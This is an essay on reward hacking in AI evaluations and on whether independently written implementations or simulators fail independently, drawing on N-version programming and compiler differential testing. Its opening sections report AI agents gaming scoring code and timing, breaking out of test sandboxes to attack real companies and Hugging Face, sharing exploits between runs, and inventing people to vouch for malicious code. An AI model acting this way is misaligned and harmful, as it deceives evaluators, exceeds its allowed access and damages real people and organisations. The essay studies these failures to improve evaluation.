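In one of METR's examples, o3 was asked to write a fast kernel, a small program that carries out an operation on a graphics processor. The scoring system had already computed the correct answer to check the result against, and was holding it in memory. The kernel o3 wrote found that answer and returned it instead of computing anything. It also interfered with the timing so that it appeared to run almost instantly.

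Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had published results with a similar fault a few months earlier. In February 2025 it announced a system that wrote kernels, claiming speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard code. Outside users ran some of the published kernels and could not reproduce the gains, and one reported a slowdown. Sakana issued a correction later that month, crediting readers who had tested the kernels. It explained that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

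Outside users exposed this fault by re-running the kernels, although some also read the code. Conditions for this kind of check were close to ideal. The published kernels were finished programs, so they could not adapt to a new set-up. Users could time a kernel and check its output against ordinary code without knowing how Sakana's scoring program worked. The claimed speed gains were also far too large to be explained by differences between graphics cards.

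### Rates in 2026

In newer tests, exploits affect the headline results. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated at the highest rate METR has recorded for a publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR normally summarises a model by its time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need for a task that the model has an even chance of completing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating.

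The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five models on its hacking tests, 475 times each. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These figures are not comparable with CAISI's because AISI counts any shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, while CAISI counts only cheating that produced a successful solution.

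### Agents that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents attack software to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but it could reach an internal service for installing software packages. The agents found a previously unknown vulnerability in that service, used it to get online, and took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

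The sandbox flaw was in a third-party product that OpenAI hosted for many workloads. A sandbox without that product would have closed this route, but the agents were good at finding others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the service broke down in early July under heavy agent activity, and OpenAI rebuilt it. The agents were online again by 8 July.

The agents had also been using the package service to pass exploits to one another, although each was supposed to be working alone. If the sandboxes being compared share a service that agents can write to, an exploit found in one can spread to the rest, and the runs are no longer independent.

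The scoring had a separate flaw. Most of the agents already had the correct flag, because they could work it out from ExploitGym's public code without attacking the target. The public version of the scoring program also checks whether the agent used the intended vulnerability. Agents had read about this check and kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy it, in many cases days after finding the flag. OpenAI's internal version did not include the check, so the extra attacks could not have raised their scores.

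OpenAI therefore already had two implementations of one scoring rule that disagreed on the runs with false solutions. Had someone scored those runs with the public program, it would presumably have rejected flags that the internal program accepted. This check would have caught the false solutions but not the break-in, which is a matter for security monitoring.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports three incidents in six runs, all involving environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name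 of the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website from an Irregular environment left open by mistake, again because a fictional target shared its name with a real domain. Two developers' models failed in much the same way with the same partner, which is good evidence that the environment was at fault. The cause was Irregular's mistake, which affected at least two of its customers, rather than the scoring or a design common to many benchmarks.

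AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers an evaluation in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations without breaching the sandbox. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in such tests, so a second institute's environment might well have allowed the same behaviour.

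Some tasks were also harder than their designers intended. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. At OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Neither case proves that impossible tasks cause agents to break out, and AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed. But a bug that makes a task unsolvable in one implementation could lead to more exploits there than in a working version, even if both sandboxes are equally secure.

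Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) connects such behaviour to faulty training environments. In a spring 2026 review, the company flagged over 10% of the environments it was using for problems including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and configuration mistakes. It later trained a model on 80 real environments with known exploits and placed it in simulated hacking tests, where another language model simulated the computer. The model tended to break out of the simulated sandbox and attack the systems beyond it, more than it had before the training. It carried over the habit of looking for exploits, even though the particular ones it had learned were of no use in the tests.

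## Whether independently written programs fail independently

A second environment exposes an exploit only if its developers did not repeat the first team's mistake. Since the late 1970s, when Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, software engineers have studied how often separate teams make the same mistake. Chen and Avizienis hoped that programs from separate teams would rarely be wrong at the same time.

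Engineers soon used the idea in real equipment, sometimes with two versions instead of three. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions the Airbus A310, whose slat and flap controls ran two programs side by side and disconnected if the outputs differed by more than a set amount. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when their two programs disagreed.

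### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose that each version fails on a random input with probability $p$, and that one version's failure makes another's no more likely. With three versions and a majority vote, the system fails when at least two of them fail. The chance that exactly two fail is $3p^2(1-p)$, and the chance that all three fail is $p^3$. Together these give

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the vote fails about three times in a million, so two extra programs of the same quality make the system more than 300 times as reliable. But if all three programs contain the same bug, the vote fails as often as a single program would, so this gain depends on the programs failing independently. If simulators failed independently, a second one would almost never share a rare bug with the first.

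### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how independently written programs can still fail on the same inputs. For each input $x$, $\theta(x)$ is the share of all programmers who might write the program whose version would get $x$ wrong. It is near 0 for easy inputs and larger for harder ones.

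A randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a random input with probability $E[\theta]$, the average of $\theta$ over the inputs that occur in use. Now choose two programmers separately. On a particular input both versions fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over inputs gives

$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the rate of coincident failures expected if the programs fail independently. Variance cannot be negative, so the actual rate is at least that high. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the two rates are equal only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. Probably few, if any, real programs meet that condition.

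Even small variations in difficulty between inputs can make joint failures much more common than independence predicts. Suppose that 1% of inputs catch out 10% of programmers, and nobody fails on the rest. A single version then fails on one input in a thousand. Independence predicts that two versions fail together on one input in a million, but the true figure is $0.01 \times 0.1^2$, or 100 in a million. A three-way majority vote fails on about 280 inputs in a million, which improves on a single version by a factor of 3.6, whereas independence predicts a factor of about 300. On any input that defeats more than half of programmers, voting makes failure more likely.

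*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a difficult input. It reports a test of 15,295 programs that people had submitted to an online judge for a puzzle about a pair of whole numbers. The programs were run on all 5,000 pairs with a first number up to 100 and a second up to 50. About 43% of them failed on 3,725 of those pairs. Exactly 3,725 pairs have the larger number first, so thousands of people had almost certainly assumed that the smaller number would come first.

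### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that work in different ways. If one method gives a difficulty of $\theta_A(x)$ and another gives $\theta_B(x)$, a version from each will fail together with probability

$$E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

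Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so the two versions may fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example above, if one method's tricky 1% of inputs did not overlap with the other's, the two versions would never fail together.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes experiments on programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, which teams in England, Norway and Finland had written separately. Researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures on the same input. Some pairs did so far more often than expected by chance, and others far less often. In the pairs with the strongest negative correlation, one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, while the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two faults could never cause failures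 on the same input.

For simulators, the formula is a reason to choose a second engine that uses different numerical methods, and not merely one with different authors.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

In the best-known test of independence, Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students had the same specification and 15 worked examples, and the organisers told them not to discuss the task with each other.

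Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The sets differed so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted versions on a million random inputs. They compared the results with those of a reference program from an earlier experiment and counted a failure if any of a version's 241 true-or-false results differed.

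Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, ten times as many and 100 standard deviations above the expected number. At least three programs failed on 704 of those inputs, and two inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

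Shared teaching does not explain this. One Irvine version failed only 97 times in the whole experiment, and one Virginia version failed on 94 of those inputs. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together, since the expected number of joint failures is 0.22.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Some of the rest were simple mistakes. One student used the wrong array index in a single function call, which caused 1,297 failures. Another forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in memory.

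The faults that programs shared were subtler. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. Although their programs shared this misconception, they mostly failed on different inputs. Each failed between 71 and 206 times because of it, but more than one failed on the same input only eight times.

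Voting still helped. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculate from the same experiment that a single version failed on average 698 times in a million, while three versions voting together failed 37 times. That is a 19-fold improvement, but if the versions had failed independently at the average rate, the three together would have failed only 1.5 times in a million.

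### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for several years. They said it did not test N-version programming at all, because it used casual classroom programming, a short specification and too little testing. Their own group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced six versions of a flight-control program and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before acceptance.

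Around 1990, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had counted identical faults, while the dispute was about whether programs fail on the same inputs. Faults in unrelated parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input, and the UCLA group had not reported a statistical test of whether failures were independent. Knight and Leveson also noted that their students' programs failed far less often than those in an earlier UCLA experiment, where the average version failed on 27% of its test cases. They said their specification was short because they had left out design details to give the programmers more freedom to differ.

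The reply is convincing on the main point, especially since a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities also rejected independence. Kelly was on the NASA team. But the original result was explicitly limited to one small program, and there is some reason to think that program was an unusually bad case.

Bishop attributes this to the specification, which combines many conditions with a logical OR. An internal error in one condition can affect the result only when all the other conditions are false. If that happens with probability $P_0$, and two versions have unrelated internal errors at rates $a$ and $b$, their visible failure rates are $aP_0$ and $bP_0$. They fail together at a rate of $abP_0$, because the same inputs expose both errors. This is $1/P_0$ times the rate of $abP_0^2$ expected if the visible failures were independent. For example, if the other conditions are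 all false one time in fifty, the two versions fail together 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

The NASA programs had little scope for this kind of masking, and their failures still coincided. According to Bishop, three versions voting together were on average only about four times as reliable as a single version. Two quite different faults in the code that detects broken sensors tended to cause failures at the same moments, when a sensor's status changed. Physics engines may well fail together too, most likely during collisions, where they do most of their difficult computation.

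More careful development reduces the problem, mainly because it leaves fewer faults to share. In a later experiment that Bishop reviews, 11 of 12 versions had no known faults left after two rounds of acceptance tests. But the remaining failures do not necessarily become more independent. Littlewood and colleagues found that as they removed the worst student programs from the calculation, the advantage of voting first shrank and then grew. In the NASA data, the advantage tended to be smaller under conditions where single versions were more reliable.

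### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, ran the missile experiment again with language models in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools, which ran 23 models between them, and asked each model for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. (Their summary of the original experiment says that 24 of the student programs failed at least once. The original table shows 21.)

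On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if failures were independent. This excess is smaller than the students' tenfold excess mostly because one very unreliable version raises the expected number. The 13 Pascal versions alone had 419 coincident failures, compared with 2.70 expected.

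The number 419 recurs in the results, and a simple explanation fits the published totals. It is that 18 of the 48 versions fail together on the same 419 inputs, and two others fail together on ten more. This would account for the 429 coincident failures, the number of voted triples that ever fail (5,452 out of 17,296), and the average number of failures per triple. Almost all of the coincident failures therefore seem to come from one widespread mistake.

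The mistake is probably the one Ron and colleagues found most often. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, the circle through them can be enormous, while a circle with the longest side as its diameter contains all three.

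Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. But their analysis suggests that this part of the specification, which asks about fitting points inside a circle, was hard rather than unclear, because the question has a definite answer. They did find a real ambiguity in two other conditions, where a program can measure an angle either directly or the other way round. Both methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results when the angle is very close to the limit. Knight and Leveson, who had revised this specification after an earlier trial, thought that none of their students' common faults came from an ambiguity in it. If even a specification prepared this carefully contains an ambiguity, the instructions for a typical training environment probably contain several.

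A single version failed on average 387.44 times in a million inputs, and a voted triple 130.99 times. At that average rate, independence predicts

$$3 \times 0.00038744^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about 0.45 failures in a million. The actual figure is roughly 290 times higher. Voting removed two-thirds of the failures, which is useful, but the students' triples had removed about 95%. The average hides a sharp split. More than two-thirds of the agents' triples never failed, and nearly all the rest contained at least two versions with the common mistake, so that voting couldn't correct it.

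### More problems and more models

Two studies from July 2026 looked at more than the missile program. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. They discarded solutions that failed three basic tests and checked whether pairs of the remaining solutions failed the same tests more often than chance would predict. On average, 65.9% of pairs did, to a statistically significant degree.

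Voting among three solutions achieved 43% of the gain that independence would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. Mixing models helped most, as voting among three solutions from a single model achieved only 27%. Changing the language helped less, and changing the prompt hardly helped. Even the best pair of models was no more reliable than the best single model (0.97 against 0.98).

The statistical test treats all test cases for a problem as equally hard, so part of the correlation may arise because some cases are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee would predict. To find out whether programs shared actual faults, Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty solutions by hand. In one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's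 values were arranged. The study left out the largest models, and the stronger models it included had less correlated failures, so today's best coding agents may fail somewhat more independently.

Almeida and colleagues used a measure more relevant to comparing simulators. They paired programs and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same input, the only case in which comparing their outputs could miss the error. They used old programs written by people and new ones written by 14 language models. One of their three tasks was the number puzzle described earlier, and a second was to determine whether one number divides another's factorial.

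| Task and failure rate of single programs | Human pairs | Model pairs | One human, one model | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Divisibility, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

The table shows how many times less often a pair fails than a single program. Mixed pairs did best on both tasks, and in some groups of programs their two members failed together less often than independent programs would, which means that people and models tended to fail on different inputs. The exact figures deserve some caution because Almeida and colleagues reached such low failure rates by discarding the less reliable programs step by step until most of those left were perfect. They warn that a single leftover fault can then dominate the result. On the third task the models failed almost everywhere, apparently because they did not produce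 the exact output format that the judge required.

Studies disagree about whether using different programming languages makes programs fail more independently. Almeida and colleagues report large gains from pairing model-written programs in different languages, in one case larger than independent failures would give, but Nogueira and colleagues found only a modest effect. Ron and colleagues found that in 81 of 146 pairs of faulty versions in different languages, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. The latter two results are probably the better guide, since the largest gains come from heavily filtered groups of programs. Translating a program from Python to Rust does not correct errors in its geometry, and the same applies to environments, which coding agents now also write.

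### A vote needs a majority, a comparison needs one dissenter

These results are less discouraging than they sound for exposing exploits with a second simulator, because most of the experiments tested a stricter requirement than that use needs. A vote gives the right answer only if most of the versions are right, but a single version that disagrees is enough to show that something is wrong.

Comparing versions can expose the agents' common mistake even when a majority vote gives the wrong answer. If one of the 18 versions that seem to share the mistake is run alongside two chosen at random from the other 47, the vote on the 419 problem inputs is right only when both added versions are free of the mistake, which happens 40% of the time. The three versions disagree unless both added versions have the mistake, so comparing them exposes the problem 87% of the time. Adding only one version exposes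 it 64% of the time.

The students' programs look even better. The published counts imply that when one version failed, a second version chosen at random failed on the same input only about 2% of the time. One unreliable program accounts for half of all the failures and lowers that figure, but without it the figure is still below 4%. A rate of 2% is far higher than independence predicts, and too high for a safety case that needs one failure in a billion. But comparing two versions would still catch about 96% of errors, so the experiment that discredited independence is quite encouraging about comparison as a check.

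Joseph, one of the critics, objected that the student experiment counted a system as failed whenever most of its versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which cannot produce the right answer has failed, whatever the reason. They were right about flight computers, but Joseph's distinction is useful for finding bugs, because two programs that are wrong in different ways still disagree. Simulators should benefit from this more than the missile program did, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must match, while two engines that both mishandle a collision will rarely send the object to exactly the same place.

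Some direct evidence suggests that comparing outputs finds more faults than voting does. Researchers ran early versions of the reactor programs against each other, investigated every discrepancy, and found 31 of 33 distinct faults. Two other experiments found only 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Bishop suggests that this was partly because those experiments counted a fault as found only when the majority was right. If two wrong programs outvoted a correct one, the fault went unrecorded even though the outputs differed.

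These figures omit any error shared by the reference program and all the other versions, because both missile experiments counted a failure only when a version differed from the reference program. Knight and Leveson acknowledge that such errors are possible but consider them very unlikely, and they note that these errors would only strengthen their case against independence. They would be a problem for someone comparing simulators, because the comparison would not reveal a flaw that all the simulators share.

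### Random inputs and trained agents

The missile tests used random inputs, and the contest tests used generated inputs covering ordinary and boundary cases. None of these inputs came from an agent rewarded for finding mistakes. This affects the results in two ways.

Low failure rates are much less reassuring when an agent is looking for failures. A bug that affects one random input in ten million has a 90% chance of going undetected in a million random tests. A training run of a billion steps would trigger it about a hundred times even if the agent acted at random, and if the bug yields a high reward, the agent will learn to return to it. The software that evolved to brake Feldt's simulated aircraft found a numerical overflow almost at once, although random braking commands might seldom have triggered it. So the 27 versions that never failed in Ron and colleagues' experiment could still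 contain bugs that an agent would find.

The agent's search also changes which inputs matter. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, inputs occur as often as they do in ordinary use. An agent that trains in implementation A instead concentrates on inputs where A is wrong in its favour, so their rarity in ordinary use no longer matters. The cross-check then depends on whether implementation B is also wrong on the input the agent has chosen, and the probability of that is $\theta$ for that input.

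The experiments give some idea of how large $\theta$ might be. For an isolated mistake, such as a wrong array index, $\theta$ is close to zero, so almost any second program would expose the exploit. For the agents' common mistake, $\theta$ was about 0.38 (18 of 48 versions), and for the reversed pairs in the number puzzle it was about 0.43. An average over random failures is only a rough guide, because the agent picks the bug that earns the most reward, and that bug may be isolated or common.

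Independently written programs may be most likely to violate their specification, and to agree with each other, in unusual situations. When Nogueira and colleagues looked only at edge cases, such as the largest permitted inputs, the share of pairs with significantly correlated failures rose from 65.9% to 71.8%. Their average measure of correlation rose from 2.04 to 3.39, but most of that increase is probably because the measure grows with the square root of the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. The remaining increase is small but unhelpful for cross-checking, since agents often find exploits at extremes, such as very fast movements, very large forces or very small bodies.

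An agent that has trained only in A has had no chance to look for mistakes in B, so B will also be wrong where the agent exploits a bug in A only if B's programmers happened to make a mistake in the same place. The tester loses this protection once the agent also trains in B, because the agent can then look for a strategy that exploits both.

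## Comparing implementations on the same inputs

A tester can easily run a program on millions of inputs, but checking the outputs is harder. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes this as a bottleneck in automated testing. Differential testing avoids this problem by comparing the outputs of different programs.

McKeeman and other engineers at the computer company Digital used the method to find bugs in C compilers, which translate C programs into processor instructions. A compiler takes an entire program as input, much as a simulator takes a sequence of actions, and in both cases most random inputs are useless.

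### Generating programs to test compilers

McKeeman ranked test inputs for C compilers on seven levels. A level 1 input is a string of random characters, which a compiler rejects almost at once. Level 3 inputs obey C's grammar. Level 4 inputs also declare every variable before using it and combine types correctly, so some of the programs run and produce outputs worth comparing. Level 7 programs resemble ones that people write, and they print their variables at the end so that an internal error may show up in the output.

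The generator builds such programs from a grammar in which every rule has a probability. It starts with a symbol for a whole program and keeps replacing symbols with randomly chosen smaller parts until only C text is left. Even the cruder levels found bugs (one compiler crashed on the number 1E1000), but the deeper parts of a compiler only run on higher-quality input. Similarly, random button presses seldom get past the opening of a game, while a trained policy runs code that random presses never reach.

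*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a much more powerful generator. In a week-long comparison with four older generators on the same compilers, Csmith's programs exposed 86 distinct crash errors, while those from McKeeman's generator exposed 9. Yet adding 10,000 Csmith programs to the existing test suite of GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, raised the share of the compiler's lines that the tests executed by less than half a percentage point. Most of the bugs were probably in code that the old tests already ran, and appeared only in combinations that those tests never tried.

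### Finding the compiler at fault

When outputs differed, McKeeman's system shortened the program before anyone read it. It tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as deleting a statement or changing a constant to 1, and kept each change that preserved the difference. This typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, often after 10,000 or more compilations. A person could then compare the short program with the C standard and see which compiler was wrong.

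Most of the bugs were in the compilers that Digital had brought in for comparison, not in its own. Similarly, when a policy is moved to a second simulator and fails, the bug may be in the second simulator.

Csmith tests C compilers by majority vote. Each program it generates prints a checksum of the program's variables. If two of three compilers give the same checksum and the third gives another, the third is suspected of having a bug. The vote only makes sense if the program has one correct output, which is hard to guarantee in C. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, after which a program may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several options. Csmith analyses each program while generating it and adds run-time checks, so that the checksum doesn't depend on undefined or unspecified behaviour. Much of the tool's 40,000 lines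 of code exists for this purpose.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested silently generated incorrect code for some valid programs. GCC's developers classed 25 of the bugs as serious enough to block a release, so these could affect real programs.

A physics engine has no equivalent of those 243 listed exceptions, and a tester who excluded every simulation involving contact would have almost nothing left to compare.

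### Why a bug common to all compilers stays invisible

If every compiler under test produced the same wrong checksum, Csmith would report no problem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this as an inherent limit of testing without an oracle, but think it seldom matters for compilers. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same incorrect output, and contrast this with the correlated failures in Knight and Leveson's missile programs. They attribute the difference to most compiler bugs being in optimisation steps that work on a compiler's internal representation of the program, which varies greatly between compilers.

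That explanation is plausible, but the method also makes shared errors less likely to appear. Csmith avoids every construct whose meaning the standard leaves open, which is where two teams would be most likely to misread the standard. Yang and colleagues also say that Csmith is poor at finding departures from the standard, because they designed it to test optimisation. Two different errors will also hardly ever produce the same checksum, whereas two wrong answers to a true-or-false question always match. The result is therefore good evidence that optimisers fail independently, but weaker evidence about simulators all written from the same few paragraphs of English.

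One of the compilers, CompCert, had an error caused by a flaw in its specification. Its developers proved most of the compiler correct with a computer-checked proof, and about six CPU-years of testing found no wrong-code errors in the version under development in early 2011. But in an earlier version, Csmith exposed instructions containing a number too large for the space available. The formal description of the processor omitted the size limit, so the proof could not rule out the error. The instructions were rejected by the assembler, a separate program that handles the compiler's output, whose developers evidently knew about the limit from another source.

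### Five environments rewritten by a coding agent

Karten and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to check faster versions of five reinforcement-learning environments. A coding agent running Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote all of the new code for less than $10 per environment. Besides the card game, the originals were:

- Pong, in a C version that its authors had already optimised
- HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner on the MuJoCo physics engine
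- PyBoy, a Game Boy emulator, running Pokémon Red
- Pokémon Showdown, an online battle server with over 100,000 lines of code

Most of the new versions use JAX, a system for running numerical code on graphics processors. Training on the new Showdown runs about 22,000 times faster than on the old one, mainly because thousands of battles can run at once. The new Game Boy emulator, written in Rust, makes training only 1.5 times faster.

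The checks have four levels. Property tests give one component a known input and compare its output with the original's. In the emulator, a test might run a single addition instruction and check the result. Interaction tests check that components affect one another correctly. If a processor instruction takes 12 clock cycles, the emulated graphics chip should also advance by 12. Rollout comparison runs 100 whole episodes in both versions with the same random seed and actions, and compares every output at every step. The outputs may differ by up to 0.001 for HalfCheetah but must match exactly for the other environments. Policy transfer trains a policy in one version and scores it in both.

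Property tests caught 68% of the bugs in the Showdown translation, interaction tests 24% and rollout comparison 8%. These figures add up to 100%, so policy transfer apparently found no bugs that the three lower levels of testing had missed. Property tests also helped to reveal that, in an early attempt at the card game, the agent had used the rules of a different game.

To test whether the lower levels were necessary, Karten and colleagues had the agent translate HalfCheetah using rollout comparison alone. It still had no working version after 42 rounds of repairs, whereas with all the levels it needed five. Rollout comparison showed that the runner moved wrongly, but not whether the cause was, for example, a force with the wrong sign or a mistake in the contact calculation. A property test catches many such errors directly, for example by checking that a matrix is symmetric when it should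 be.

The contrast is probably less sharp than it looks. Elsewhere the paper reports 20 rounds and $3.26 for the whole HalfCheetah translation, which went through four methods of calculating contact. The five rounds and $0.82 in the comparison are a quarter of those totals, so they may cover only one of the four methods. The run that failed cost only $0.17. On Pong, rollout comparison alone was enough, taking 15 rounds against 13.

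Comparing only a policy's scores in two simulators provides even less information than the agent gets from its rollouts. A rollout at least shows the step at which the two versions first differ. For example, one of the paper's sample repair prompts describes two emulators that match for frames 0 to 846 and then differ in a pixel of frame 847.

### The transfer results

For each environment, Karten and colleagues trained ten policies in each version and ran all twenty in both. The table gives average scores, with win rates against a scripted opponent for Showdown and the card game. MJX, the reference for HalfCheetah, is a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors.

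| Environment | Policies trained in | Score in new version | Score in reference | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | C (reference) | 28.01 | 28.04 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Pong | JAX (new) | 28.23 | 28.22 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| HalfCheetah | MJX (reference) | 1398 | 1389 | 9 | 100 |
| HalfCheetah | JAX (new) | 1026 | 1133 | 107 | 100 |
| Pokémon Red | PyBoy (reference) | 12.01 | 11.99 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
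| Pokémon Red | Rust (new) | 12.06 | 12.06 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| Showdown | Showdown (reference) | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.000 | 0.02 |
| Showdown | JAX (new) | 0.406 | 0.406 | 0.000 | 0.02 |
| Card game | Python (reference) | 0.575 | 0.543 | 0.032 | 0.05 |
| Card game | JAX (new) | 0.583 | 0.558 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The margins belong to a statistical procedure called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". An ordinary significance test looks for evidence that two averages differ, and if the data are noisy it may find none even when they do. TOST puts the burden the other way round. It starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as some margin $\Delta$, in one direction or the other, and declares the versions equivalent only if the data rule out both possibilities. With an observed average difference $\bar d$ and a standard error $s$, both

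$$\frac{\bar d + \Delta}{s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\Delta - \bar d}{s}$$

have to exceed a critical value. At the 5% level the value is about 1.83 if the test compares each of ten policies with itself.

Karten and colleagues report that all ten rows pass, but the row for HalfCheetah policies trained in JAX doesn't show equivalence by the paper's own margin. In that row, $\bar d$ is 107 and $\Delta$ is 100, so the second expression is negative whatever the standard error is.

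It doesn't suggest an exploit either. A policy that exploited an error in the new version should score lower elsewhere, but these policies trained in the new version and scored higher in MJX. The ten policies' scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 600 on an average of about 1,100.

The other HalfCheetah row passes only if the test paired each policy's two scores and the correlation between the paired scores is above roughly 0.95, which is quite possible when the same policy runs in nearly identical physics. If the test treated the two sets of ten scores as unrelated, the standard error would be about 225, far too large for a difference of 9 to establish equivalence within 100. The card-game rows also need pairing to pass. The Pong, Pokémon Red and Showdown rows pass with or without it.

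(For the card game, the paper's table and text also disagree about which score belongs to which version. According to the table, both groups of policies did slightly better in the JAX version, as if it were a little easier. According to the text, each group did slightly better in the version it had trained in, which is what one would expect if policies had picked up quirks of their own version. The differences are small enough to be noise, but it would be good to know which account is right.)

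The margins are between 4% and 10% of the scores, so a policy that gained less than that from a bug could pass the test even though its score depended on one implementation.

### Weak policies never reach the differences

Policy transfer tests only the states that the trained policies visit, and some of these policies were weak. Policies trained on the original Showdown won only 31% of their battles against a scripted opponent, and those trained on the JAX version won 41%. Each group had the same win rate on both versions, so the gap between the groups presumably reflects how much training each could complete, not a difference in the rules.

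The exact match is only partly reassuring, because the two versions may well behave differently in rare cases. The game has 2,834 species and 1,370 moves, and the translation leaves out some minor modules for rare cases in the rules. The win rates most likely showed no difference because these policies rarely or never reached those cases. A much stronger player, or one that had found something profitable in a rare rule, might reach them.

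The same applies to the 100 matched episodes. A bug that affects one episode in a thousand would have about a 90% chance of appearing in none of them. Karten and colleagues say that their results cover only the inputs they tested, and that a formal proof over every reachable state would be impractical for these environments.

### A copy keeps the original's bugs

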